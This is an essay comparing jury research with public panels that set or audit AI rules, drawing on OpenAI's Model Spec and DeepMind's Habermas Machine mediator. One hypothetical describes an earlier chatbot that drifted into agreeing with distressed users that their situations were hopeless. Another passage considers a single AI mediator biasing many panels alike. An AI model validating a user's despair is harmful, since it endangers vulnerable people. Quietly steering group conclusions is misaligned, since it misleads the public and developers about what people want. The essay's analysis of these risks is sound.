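Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night that she has lost her job and thinks her family would be better off without her. She asks it to talk to her and not to give her a phone number. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line and says it can't discuss the subject further. A panel has to choose between a rule that requires this response and one that lets the chatbot keep talking to her while also offering the number.

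From the user's side, the story might begin with friends who didn't answer her calls. Only the chatbot would reply at that hour, so she asked it for one kindness. It refused, and she sat alone until morning. This version has a problem, a goal, an action and a consequence, so the story model predicts that most members would favour letting the chatbot talk. It leaves out the company's motive, but members would probably supply one. If they reasoned like Hastie's students, they would often decide that the company cared more about lawsuits than about her.

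The developer's story would start earlier, with a previous version of the chatbot that talked to distressed users for hours and gradually began to agree that their situations were hopeless. The company consulted clinicians, who advised it to direct people to trained staff quickly. The company wrote the rule, the chatbot followed it, and the woman had a number she could call. In this story the company has a respectable motive and the hand-off solves a known problem, so more members would probably support it.

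In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) suggests a similar pair of narratives for an imaginary lawsuit over a painkiller. The family's lawyer would begin with a company racing a competitor to market, and the company's lawyer would begin with patients who need treatment. Hastie calls this advice an untested conjecture, and its application to a chatbot is one too.

If the panel heard both stories told equally well, much of the advantage should cancel out, as it did in the story-order experiment. Members might still be more confident than the evidence justified.

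The same issue looks different when expressed as a rate. Imagine that in 10,000 conversations like this one, 30 users come to serious harm under the hand-off rule and 20 under the rule that lets the chatbot talk. In 5 of those 20 cases, the chatbot's words made things worse. Letting the chatbot talk is still better if the rules are judged by total harm.

The story model implies that panel members would imagine a typical user and reason about that person, so panels could disagree if their members imagined different people. These numbers alone aren't enough for the model to predict which rule a panel would choose. Numbers would matter to members mainly where they supported a story. Hastie and Pennington believe the DNA statistics in the Simpson trial affected jurors this way, though they reached that view after the verdict.

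The five users the chatbot harmed are easier to tell a story about than the ten it protected, because nobody can identify those ten or point to the sentence that helped them. So a panel might choose the hand-off even though it leads to more harm. But members could also choose it on principle, if they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. To separate these explanations, researchers could first give comparable panels the user's story, the developer's story, both, or only the rates, and then ask every panel to judge the rule from the same full figures. If the panels' judgments still differed according to what they had read first, the stories would be affecting the result.

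### Who chooses the cases, and in what order?

Whoever selects the cases decides which stories a panel can tell. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study, for example, ranked replies to prompts the company had picked. A developer that finds its cases in complaints and news reports will mostly find failures, since a user who calls a crisis line and feels better has little reason to write to the company. A developer that chooses cases from its own successes will create the opposite bias.

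Random sampling would be fairer but could miss rare harms. If one hand-off in 100 goes badly, a random sample of ten conversations has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of including no bad outcome. Even a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none. Somebody therefore has to add rare cases deliberately, which makes them look more common than they are. The developer can tell the panel the true rate, but the story model suggests people will underuse that kind of information. Letting critics of the company choose some of the cases would at least stop one side from controlling the selection.

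The order of cases could matter too. Holyoak and Simon found that the shifts produced by the libel case influenced students' decisions in a later case about different legal issues. A panel that started with the woman the chatbot turned away might come to value open conversation more, then apply that value to a question about medication. If it had started with a user the chatbot had harmed, it might approach the medication question more cautiously.

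Panel members might also treat early cases as precedents for later ones. When Hastie and Pennington observed four judges deciding mock trials, the judges tended to compare each trial with cases they remembered instead of working through the legal checklist. Four judges are too few to support a general conclusion, but panel members who have to rank dozens of replies might take the same shortcut. Researchers could detect the effect by giving the same cases to several panels in different random orders.

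### Past events and future rules

A trial story explains something that has already happened. A panel that audits an AI has a similar task, although the transcript usually settles what the chatbot wrote, leaving members to infer what the user meant and what happened afterwards. A panel that specifies a norm has to think about future conversations between a model and users the panel knows nothing about. Bornstein and Greene mention that jurors sometimes predict whether a defendant will be dangerous or how much pain a victim will suffer, but these predictions are about one person, whereas a norm covers everyone who uses the model.

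The matching step also changes, because jurors match their story to a fixed verdict category, while a panel drafting a norm can rewrite the category. If the hand-off rule seems cruel in the woman's case, members can add an exception for people who ask to keep talking. That exception fits her story, but it would also apply to a user whose despair deepens with every reply.

Competing interpretations may be more useful to a panel setting AI values than they were to Holstein's juries. A jury has to reach a verdict about one set of events, so each new interpretation makes agreement harder. A panel's rule has to work for everyone who might send the same message, including a lonely user, a user in immediate danger and a novelist researching a character.

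## Can panels understand and apply written rules?

To match their story to a verdict, jurors have to understand what the verdict requires, and many don't. Mock jurors typically understand only 50 to 70 per cent of a judge's standard instructions, according to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*. Recordings of real juries are more encouraging, because jurors with a copy of the instructions often correct one another. A panel auditing an AI would have the same need to understand the norms.

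### How researchers test comprehension

Jurors are poor judges of how well they understood their instructions. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of jurors said the law was clear, but tests of comprehension give much lower figures. Researchers test comprehension with true-or-false, multiple-choice or short-answer questions, or by asking people to explain an instruction in their own words. This last method, the paraphrase test, is the hardest because people get no prompts and may leave out something they understood.

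In the late 1970s, Robert and Veda Charrow tested people called for jury service in Maryland by asking them to paraphrase jury instructions. In the first experiment, 35 people paraphrased fourteen standard instructions and got about 54 per cent of the essential content right. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions and tested them on 48 new people. Steele and Thornburg report in *Jury Instructions* that comprehension was 35 per cent higher overall than with the original versions. It improved even for conceptually difficult instructions, which is evidence against the claim by some lawyers that jurors struggle because the law itself is difficult.

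Steele and Thornburg asked 60 people called for jury service in Dallas to paraphrase jury instructions. Only 13 per cent of the paraphrases of standard instructions were correct, compared with 25 per cent for rewritten ones. These figures probably understate what people understood, because participants heard each instruction once, without the context of a trial, and got no credit for anything they understood but didn't mention.

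Elwork, Sales and Alfini used short-answer questions instead. They recruited 314 paid volunteers in Nebraska, who watched a video of a judge reading the instructions for a murder or burglary case. In a separate test, 18 mock juries watched a trial and deliberated before the researchers questioned some of their members. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Test | Standard instructions | Rewritten instructions |
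|---|---|---|
| Murder case, no deliberation | 51% | 66% after one rewrite, 80% after two |
| Burglary case, no deliberation | 65% | 80% |
| Members of mock juries, after deliberation | 40% | 78% |

*Juridic Decisions in Ignorance of the Law or in Light of It* (1977), an earlier paper by the same researchers, included some participants who received no instructions. They scored as well as those who heard the standard instructions. People can often answer questions about a rule from common sense, so a good score doesn't show that they learned anything from the text. Anyone testing whether a panel understands a model specification should also test some people who haven't read it.

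British evidence points the same way. *Jurors Don't Understand Judges* (2010), a news story by the radio station Heart about Cheryl Thomas's research in England, reports that fewer than a third of jurors fully understood the judge's directions. A juror who understood most of a direction would presumably not have met that standard.

The Scottish Government's mock-jury study, published in 2019, examined jurors' deliberations. Ipsos' *Getting inside the jury room* reports that 863 members of the public formed 64 juries, watched a filmed rape or assault trial and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The Scottish Government lists misunderstandings that came up relatively often, without giving a percentage for each. Some jurors thought the accused had to prove their innocence, and others did not realise that a person who admits causing an injury can still plead self-defence. According to the Scottish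 Government's *Scottish jury research*, requiring a unanimous verdict did not make the juries' discussion of the law more accurate.

Some people outside Scotland also believe that defendants must prove their innocence. In a 1976 study in Florida, 116 people called for jury service took a test, some of them after watching a video of a judge's instructions. Only half of those who watched the video understood that a defendant does not have to present any evidence.

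### Why people misunderstand

Some instructions are hard to read. The Charrows found that people struggled with passive verbs, multiple negatives, misplaced phrases and verbs turned into nouns. *Tackling Legalese* (2014) reports an experiment in which people also did worse when an instruction relied on information they had not received.

In one particularly bad example, Illinois judges once told jurors in death penalty cases to choose a lesser sentence if they did not unanimously find that there were "no mitigating factors sufficient to preclude" a death sentence. This meant that a single juror who saw a good enough reason for leniency could prevent an execution. The instruction contained four negatives. When a linguist informally tested the word "preclude" on students, many thought it meant the opposite of "conclude".

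Lawyers write this way partly because appeal courts check whether instructions are legally accurate but pay little attention to whether jurors can follow them. Severance and Loftus, in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, describe convoluted wording as a side effect of these appeals. In one Missouri case, a judge answered a confused jury by pointing to the relevant instructions and highlighting parts of them. Everyone agreed the answer was accurate, but the appeal court ruled that the judge should not have given it.

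Ordinary words can also mislead jurors who already have their own idea of what the law forbids. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, but jurors often treat it as deliberate wrongdoing. One juror in Arizona excused a teenager who "didn't purposely set out to be negligent". In a Texas case, a juror refused to find that a young driver could have avoided a collision, because that would "make a criminal of the boy". Another juror then changed their vote. Hastie and Pennington described the same problem with jurors' image of kidnapping.

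### What real juries get wrong

The Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film juries' deliberations as part of a study of the effects of discussing evidence during a trial. Diamond and colleagues analysed 50 civil juries in Tucson. More than 95 per cent of jurors agreed to take part, but every lawyer and party also had to consent, so the study covered only 22 per cent of eligible trials.

The jurors made 78,864 comments, 17 per cent of which concerned the law. Of those, 79 per cent were accurate and 16 per cent showed a misunderstanding. In another 3 per cent, the juror apparently knew the rule and rejected it. The rest were ambiguous.

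Diamond and colleagues traced each misunderstanding to its cause and checked whether another juror or the judge corrected it. They also identified seven juries whose misunderstandings explicitly affected the damages they awarded.

| Cause | Example | Share of misunderstandings | Share corrected | Awards affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Reading "and" as "or" | 28% | 49% | 1 |
| Structure | Not seeing how two instructions fit together | 15% | 45% | 4 |
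| Omission | Considering insurance, which the instructions didn't mention | 57% | 46% | 2 |

Plain English could therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the misunderstandings. More than half came from gaps in the instructions, which jurors filled with their own assumptions. Jurors know that people have insurance and lawyers charge fees, so they wondered whether to adjust the award for these things. Legally they shouldn't, but most judges never told them.

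The number of errors is also a poor guide to their consequences. Structural errors were the least common, but they accounted for four of the seven affected awards. In all four cases, the plaintiff was partly to blame for the accident. Suppose someone with $10,000 in medical bills and no other losses is half at fault. The law would give that person $5,000, but a jury that wanted to cover the bills could set the total damages at $20,000, so that half would be enough. These juries gave no sign of realising that raising the total in this way conflicted with their instructions.

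In the one case where a language error affected the award, the judge's answer to a question made the confusion worse. The jurors read that they could award money for "services rendered", which meant medical services, and wondered whether this included lawyers' fees. They asked the judge, who told them to reread the same page. They took this as a yes and added a third to the award.

These results are much better than those from comprehension tests. One reason may be that every juror had a copy of the instructions, and in 46 of the 50 juries somebody read part of them aloud. In an earlier mock-jury study where the jurors had no copy, only 51 per cent of their references to the law were correct. But the recordings and the tests measure different things, because a juror who misunderstands the law can keep quiet during deliberations but has to answer every question in a test. The recordings also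 came from fairly routine cases, with instructions averaging 17 pages. In the 2010 corruption trial of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, jurors received more than 100 pages and reported spending several days trying to understand them.

### What helps, and by how much?

Rewriting instructions has the best-measured benefits. It raised scores by 15 to 38 percentage points in tests by Elwork and colleagues. *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions Jurors Can Understand* also reports that both students and actual jurors answered more accurately after a rewrite. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of international research, describes the evidence for plain language as "vast". Nearly all of that evidence comes from the United States, where instructions tend to be relatively complex, so rewriting might help less where instructions are already simpler.

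Written copies help people remember and repeat a rule, but the review found mixed evidence on whether they lead to deeper understanding. The Arizona recordings suggest this is because jurors can use the text to correct a misreading, but rereading an unclear phrase doesn't explain it. Jurors or judges corrected 75 per cent of the errors in which someone had misread ordinary words, often because another juror could point to the text. For example, one juror thought a product only had to be defective for the company to be liable, until another noticed that the instruction read "defective and unreasonably dangerous". But they corrected only 28 per cent of errors about technical terms, or 59 per cent excluding the jury that struggled with "services rendered".

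Giving jurors instructions before the evidence as well as after it improves comprehension and memory of the evidence. This is plausible because people who already know the rule can tell which facts matter. The Scottish review found no evidence that early instructions lead jurors to make up their minds too soon, which some lawyers worry about.

Judges can also give jurors a "route to verdict", a list of questions to answer in order. The review found that these guides help jurors apply the law correctly more than ordinary written directions do, though fewer studies have tested them. It warns that jurors may ignore the guide if the judge's spoken directions don't match it. In an early American test, a jury with step-by-step instructions reached a verdict in 95 minutes, while one with standard instructions could not agree. The test used only one jury for each version, so the difference could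 easily be due to chance.

A panel auditing an AI could use a similar guide. To apply the rule "do not ask users to justify a lawful business", members would decide whether the business was lawful, then whether the AI made the user defend it before helping. If they disagreed, the organisers could see which question they had answered differently.

Explaining how a rule differs from one that people confuse it with may also help. Some Arizona jurors wrongly applied the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" to civil claims. Jurors made this kind of error in two of the 15 trials where a lawyer explained the difference, and in eight of the 19 where lawyers discussed the standard of proof but didn't explain the difference. The sample is too small to rule out chance. The Model Spec's paired examples of compliant and violating replies rely on the same idea.

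### Telling people to ignore something

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard, such as a news report or a witness's improper answer. These instructions often fail. Devine and colleagues list pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence among the factors that consistently affect jury decisions, although the law expects jurors to ignore both. Objecting to evidence may even draw attention to it. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis suggesting that evidence has more impact if the judge overrules an objection to it.

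The Arizona juries did better than this research would predict. In a sample of 13 trials, Diamond and colleagues examined 234 objections that the judge had upheld. For 79 per cent of these objections, the jury had learned nothing new from the forbidden question or answer. Jurors later discussed the subject of only 14 of the objections, and the researchers could trace the discussion directly to the forbidden material in two. Both involved the same witness, and when one juror brought up the testimony, others pointed out that it was hearsay.

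This doesn't show that people can ignore damaging information, because these trials rarely revealed any. A criminal jury that accidentally learns about a defendant's previous convictions has much more to ignore.

The instruction not to discuss insurance was a harder test, and some jurors disobeyed it. About 86 per cent of the comments in which jurors knowingly rejected the law concerned insurance or lawyers' fees. These jurors understood the rule but thought the information was relevant to fair compensation. Even so, Diamond and colleagues found no verdict that this resistance had explicitly changed.

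Diamond and Neil Vidmar have argued elsewhere that keeping a topic from jurors works only when they are unlikely to think of it themselves. Many members of an AI panel will have read about chatbots harming users, so asking them to forget it would probably achieve little. Organisers could instead include the best-known cases in the briefing and explain how common such harms are.

Auditors may also dislike the rule they have to apply. Someone who thinks a chatbot should write erotica might be reluctant to mark an explicit story as a violation. Organisers could ask separately whether the reply breaks the rule and whether the rule should change, so that auditors can record their objection.

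### Rewriting a jury instruction and a model rule

Linguists helped rewrite California's jury instructions in 2003 (*How to Talk So Juries Will Listen*, 2021). Randall, Butz and colleagues (2019) quote the old and new versions of an instruction about witnesses' memory. The table shows both versions, along with a sentence OpenAI quoted from its Model Spec in 2025 and a possible plain rewrite of that sentence.

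| Subject | Original | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses' memory | "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." | California's 2003 wording: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." |
| Requests involving opinions | "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." | The model should usually help with a request, whatever opinion it supports. |

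The California rewrite solves the problem by replacing abstract nouns with verbs, dropping the double negative and making clear who forgets. Rewriting the Model Spec sentence also makes it easier to read, but no easier to apply. If a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, panel members could still disagree about whether this counts as an opinion, whether the model should correct the claim, and what exceptions "usually" allows.

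A more useful version would have to settle these questions:

*If a user asks for the best case for a political or moral view, write it, whichever side it supports. Don't add opposing arguments unless the user asks for them. If the case relies on a false factual claim, point that out. Refuse only if the reply would break a safety rule.*

This version is longer, and each sentence contains a decision an editor could not have inferred from the original. OpenAI might disagree with some of these decisions. Someone with authority over the rule has to fill the gaps in the original, which resemble the omissions that caused most of the misunderstandings in Arizona. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, but any rule about political requests will raise the same questions.

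OpenAI partly fills such gaps with worked examples and lists of considerations for difficult cases. It also tries to explain how rules fit together, which might prevent structural errors. For instance, "Do not lie" and "Be warm" could conflict when a user shares a bad poem. OpenAI explains in the Spec that the model should be polite but should not tell white lies that flatter the user and work against their interests.

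### Who interprets the Model Spec?

In its 2025 study, OpenAI avoided the comprehension problem by having an AI model apply the Model Spec, so participants didn't have to study a long document and confusing wording could not distort their answers.

This approach also hides why a participant and the model disagree. The participant may dislike the rule, the model may have misread it, or the rule may be too vague to favour either reply. Only the first is a reason to change what the rule requires. Agreement is ambiguous too, because participants might like the replies the model chose but object to the rule's wording, or interpret it differently from the model.

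OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves too much open for anyone to apply it entirely objectively. When its staff reviewed the final proposals, they could explain the Spec's intended meaning, but they could not do this for the hundreds of thousands of rankings used to produce those proposals. The company recommends testing whether the results change when a different model interprets the Spec.

In 2026, OpenAI wrote that a good rule should let one reader answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule, apart from some borderline cases. This is a sensible test of consistency, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often two readers agree. It does say it revises the Spec when it finds ambiguities that lead reasonable readers to different behaviour.

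OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios, called Model Spec Evals, partly to check whether its models interpret the document as intended. A poor score could mean that a model misunderstood a rule, or that it understood the rule but didn't follow it. Diamond and colleagues could often separate these two errors because jurors said what they thought the law was. Researchers could ask a model to explain the rule before applying it, although its explanation might not reflect how it chose its answer.

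Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers notice when rules about AI are incomplete. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people explored two unfamiliar AI bills with an AI system that answered questions and cited the text. When asked what they would change, participants mostly raised questions about how the bills would work in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. A drafter who already knows what a rule is supposed to mean can easily miss such gaps.

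The study doesn't show how many vague provisions the participants overlooked, and the system's suggested questions influenced what they explored. Participants rarely opened the cited passages to check the AI's answers, whereas Arizona jurors regularly went back to their instructions. A panel that relied on an AI to explain a model specification might therefore apply the AI's interpretation without noticing where it differed from the text.

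A developer could measure these problems directly by giving 60 people the same 20 replies and asking which ones break a particular rule. A third of the people would see the original rule, a third a rewritten version, and a third only its subject. Several AI models would do the same task. If people who had never seen the rule agreed with one another as often as those who had, the rule's wording would be adding little. If people agreed with one another but the models didn't agree with them, the developer would know not to let a model apply the rule on the public's behalf.

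## Who has the most influence over a panel's result?

The foreperson, who chairs a jury's deliberation, talks far more than other jurors and seems to affect the size of money awards, but there is less evidence that forepersons change verdicts. Public-input exercises on AI rarely have a foreperson. Instead, an organiser, a moderator or an AI system determines what participants consider and often writes the final text, which participants may have no chance to reject.

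### How juries choose a foreperson

Juries usually choose a foreperson quickly, and Devine and colleagues report that jurors barely discuss who would be good at it. The job tends to go to someone who sits at the end of the table, speaks early or is the first to mention that the jury needs a foreperson. Forepersons are also more likely than other jurors to be men and to have served on a jury before, and they tend to have more education and higher status.

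*First among Strangers* (Sprain, Black and Gastil, 2019) cites a 1978 study in which only 9 per cent of 155 forepersons were women, when chance would have produced 46 per cent. The paper's own survey covered 206 trials in the Seattle area in 2004. Women made up 40 per cent of the forepersons and 52 per cent of the other jurors. The typical foreperson had some graduate education, while the typical juror had a college degree. Forepersons were also more confident in their ability to take part in politics and voted more regularly, but they didn't know significantly more about politics.

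Feller (2017), in *One Voice Among Many*, analysed videos of 22 mock juries and found that women and people of colour were again under-represented as forepersons. Only about a fifth of the 249 jurors said they had wanted to be foreperson. The others said they lacked the knowledge or skill. A panel on AI values that picked its own chair in the first few minutes would therefore probably choose someone for their confidence more than for their knowledge of the subject.

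### Do forepersons change the outcome?

Forepersons do 25 to 35 per cent of the talking, according to two studies that Devine and colleagues review. An equal share in a jury of twelve would be about 8 per cent. Forepersons also affect when other jurors speak and for how long.

The evidence of influence is strongest for money. In Diamond and Casper's 1992 experiment, the correlation between the award a foreperson favoured before deliberation and the jury's final award was .44. This sounds like a lot of influence, but every juror's preference should have some correlation with the result. Suppose the members of a jury of n people have independent preferences and the award is simply their average. The correlation between any one member's preference and the award would then be

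correlation = 1 / √n

which is 0.41 for six jurors and 0.29 for twelve. The .44 would therefore be unremarkable in a jury of six, and it shows special influence only if other jurors' preferences predicted the award less well.

Other studies give stronger evidence that forepersons influence awards. A 1991 study found that forepersons' preferences predicted awards especially well in larger juries, where each member should matter less if juries simply average their members' preferences. In two older experiments, jurors secretly working for the researchers argued for particular amounts, and the researchers found that forepersons influenced the award.

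Devine and colleagues found no study in which forepersons had disproportionate influence over whether the jury held a defendant liable. This may be because a verdict has only a few options, so the foreperson usually faces a clear majority. When jurors each favour a different sum in damages, there is no such majority, so the foreperson has more room to suggest a figure.

*Deliberation Quality* (Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues, 2007) surveyed jurors and legal professionals from 179 criminal trials in Indiana and found that the foreperson's initial position was strongly related to the verdict. This relationship could arise even if forepersons had no special influence, because they usually belong to the majority. If nine of twelve jurors favour conviction, a foreperson chosen at random has a 75 per cent chance of favouring it too, and the jury will often convict regardless of who the foreperson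 is. To isolate the foreperson's effect, researchers would have to compare juries with the same starting split but forepersons on different sides.

Forepersons could also influence a close verdict through the order of voting. In a 1988 experiment with evenly split mock juries, 75 per cent acquitted when the jurors favouring acquittal voted first, 61 per cent when those favouring conviction did, and 69 per cent when everyone voted at once. Devine and colleagues suggest that a foreperson might start a vote with known allies, or call one at a convenient moment. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, a foreperson could affect the result without making an argument.

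### Which other jurors get heard?

The Chicago Jury Project found in the 1950s that upper-class men participated most in deliberations. In *Representation through Participation*, Cornwell and Hans checked whether this was still true, using questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 criminal juries in the Bronx, Los Angeles, Washington and Maricopa County. Jurors rated their own participation from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal").

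Education still made a small difference. Jurors who had not gone beyond high school rated their participation about a quarter of a point lower than those with postgraduate education. The gap between the highest and lowest income groups was about the same size. Black jurors rated their participation about 0.4 points higher than white jurors did, contrary to what earlier research on small groups had suggested. Men and women did not differ overall, but women in Los Angeles reported participating less than women elsewhere.

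Self-ratings are a weak measure, because about 85 per cent of jurors chose one of the top three levels, and two people who spoke equally often might rate themselves differently. Researchers who taped real civil juries in Arizona found that men did speak more than women.

People who talk equally may also differ in how much they persuade others. ASU News' *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence* describes research on jury deliberation in which expressing anger made men's arguments more credible and women's less credible. A chair who gave everyone equal speaking time would not remove that difference.

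### When a moderator runs the discussion

Inequality seems to be smaller in Deliberative Polls, where trained moderators run the discussion. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) analysed transcripts and surveys from five American polls, four of them online, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke or in how many words or statements they contributed. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13.

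Siu then tested whether groups moved towards the average opinion of their more advantaged members. If those members had no extra influence, groups should move towards that average about half the time.

| More advantaged members | Share of groups that moved towards their opinion |
|---|---|
| Men | 51.5% |
| People with a four-year degree | 54.2% |
| People with incomes of $60,000 or more | 52.6% |
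| White participants | 48.4% |

People who talked more did not have significantly more influence either. These results fit the near-zero domination scores that Luskin and colleagues found in a larger set of polls. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, which is the opposite of what critics of deliberation would expect.

Results varied somewhat around these averages, and in one poll 71 per cent of groups moved towards the views of the better educated. Siu helps to run Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, so she has a professional interest in the method. Every group had a moderator, so the study can't show that moderators caused the equality.

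If the moderators of the online polls influenced the results, they used a lot of power to do it. They could mute a speaker or move people up and down the queue. A muted participant could not ignore the moderator or argue back, as jurors can when a foreperson tries to silence them.

Software can do some of this work, as it did in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants agreed to a similar extent, whether the moderator was an AI or a human, that the discussion was valuable and that the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings measure participants' satisfaction, not whether the choice of moderator changed their conclusions.

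### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator writes the group's position, unlike an automated moderator, which manages the conversation. The best-studied example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 British adults, most of them recruited through an online research platform.

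Participants worked in groups of about five but never spoke to one another. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and picked the winner. It repeated this process to produce several statements, which the participants then rated and ranked.

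Each participant then wrote a private critique of the group's top-ranked statement. The system used the critiques to draft revisions, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the top-ranked original statement and the top-ranked revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

### Did people prefer it to a human mediator?

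Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 more groups and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

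A separate set of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that the AI would outperform a professional. The AI was also much faster, taking seconds rather than several minutes.

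Critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that used the critiques.

### What happened to minority views?

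To see whose opinions the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore gave the minority slightly more influence over the text than its share of the group.

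People's own opinions, by contrast, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Across the three main experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions that began with the group divided, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A statement can include a minority's reasons and still lead people towards the majority's conclusion. The measure also captures only which side a statement leans towards, so it could miss the loss of an unusual argument that fits neither side.

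Groups became less divided overall. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the larger side of a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to that happening in one of every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

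Learning what others think does not seem to be enough to explain this. In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. But a text that claims to speak for the group may have more social influence than four separate opinions, even if its arguments are no better. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same statement but telling some of them that a stranger wrote it.

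An AI mediator may not be necessary for this effect. Opinions also converged when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that drafting a shared statement matters more than who drafts it.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people, demographically representative of the UK, who met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023. The participants considered nine questions, with no expert witnesses or fact-finding. There was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

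Separate groups could have moved the same way because they found the better arguments or because a bias in the AI pushed them all. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias by checking whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards "agree" also moved further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant, and they conclude that bias did not cause the shifts.

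That conclusion is too strong, because the same system mediated every group. If it consistently made one argument about prisons sound better, every group would have heard that version, and comparing the groups would reveal little. A more convincing test would give similar groups different mediators.

### Criticisms and a 2026 experiment

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs can get a well-written statement of them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the experiments, objects that AI should support the human relationships that define democratic participation. Participants who never meet cannot build trust, which matters if they later have to live with a compromise. But they also don't have to worry about how others will react to an unpopular opinion. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported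 unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that if the model that predicts participants' rankings is less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, it will in effect miscount their votes. This problem is harder to notice because participants rank only the statements that reach them and never see the drafts the system has already rejected using those predictions.

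Whoever chooses the rule for combining rankings also influences the result, by deciding how much a lone dissenter counts. Most participants would never know that someone had made that choice. Suppose five people would rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another draft 6 each. The first draft wins by 37 points to 30 if the rule maximises the total, but the second wins if the rule protects the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule.

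The essay also discusses a larger system, in which a thousand people could form 100 tables of ten and the AI would combine the tables' statements in stages. This process could easily lose a minority view. If 30 per cent of the public holds a view and people sit at random, its supporters will outnumber its opponents at only about 5 per cent of tables. If the system passed on only each table's majority conclusion, it would nearly eliminate the view in the first round. Passing on dissenting reasons as well might prevent this.

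These experiments used old language models, and a mediator built today would probably write better statements. But someone would still have to decide which rule to use and whose questions to ask.

In a 2026 experiment on whether people accept decisions they dislike, Fulay and colleagues tested a different role for AI. Some participants spoke to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. A model then estimated each interviewee's support for several policies and picked out relevant parts of the interview for others to hear. Participants could dispute the model's estimate of their own position, a safeguard the Habermas Machine lacked. Exploring the display of other people's views did not consistently make participants more curious about those who disagreed or more willing to engage with them. Software also chose the three people everyone heard from first, and the experiment didn't test whether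 a different three would have left a different impression.

### Do organisers now have more power than participants?

People who are not on a panel can still affect its result by choosing the questions, merging or summarising the answers, or writing the final text.

| Setting | Who chooses the questions? | Who writes the result? | Can participants reject the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Prosecutors or plaintiffs, and the judge | Jurors choose from fixed verdicts | Yes, by refusing to agree |
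| Anthropic's 2023 vote | Researchers set the topic, and participants added statements | Researchers | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI staff chose the prompts | AI models and staff | No |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers, with an AI's help | An AI model | Partly, by ranking drafts and criticising the winner |

In the two developers' exercises, the organisers had more power than any participant. For example, Anthropic's researchers deleted the statement about reporting illegal activity, which had more effect than any one person's votes could have.

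But no individual should have much power in an exercise with 1,000 people, so this comparison is an easy test to pass. It matters more whether the organisers had more influence than all the participants together. Anthropic's researchers probably did not, because they selected principles by popularity and would have broken their own rule by including one that most people opposed. OpenAI's staff had more freedom, since they could reject a popular proposal on principle.

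The Habermas Machine gives participants more control over wording than either exercise did, but it also concentrates power in a new way. A hundred juries have a hundred forepersons, whose biases will partly cancel out, but if one AI model writes the statements for a hundred panels, any bias it has will push them all in the same direction. The panels would then agree with one another more, and a developer could mistake that agreement for evidence of what the public wants.

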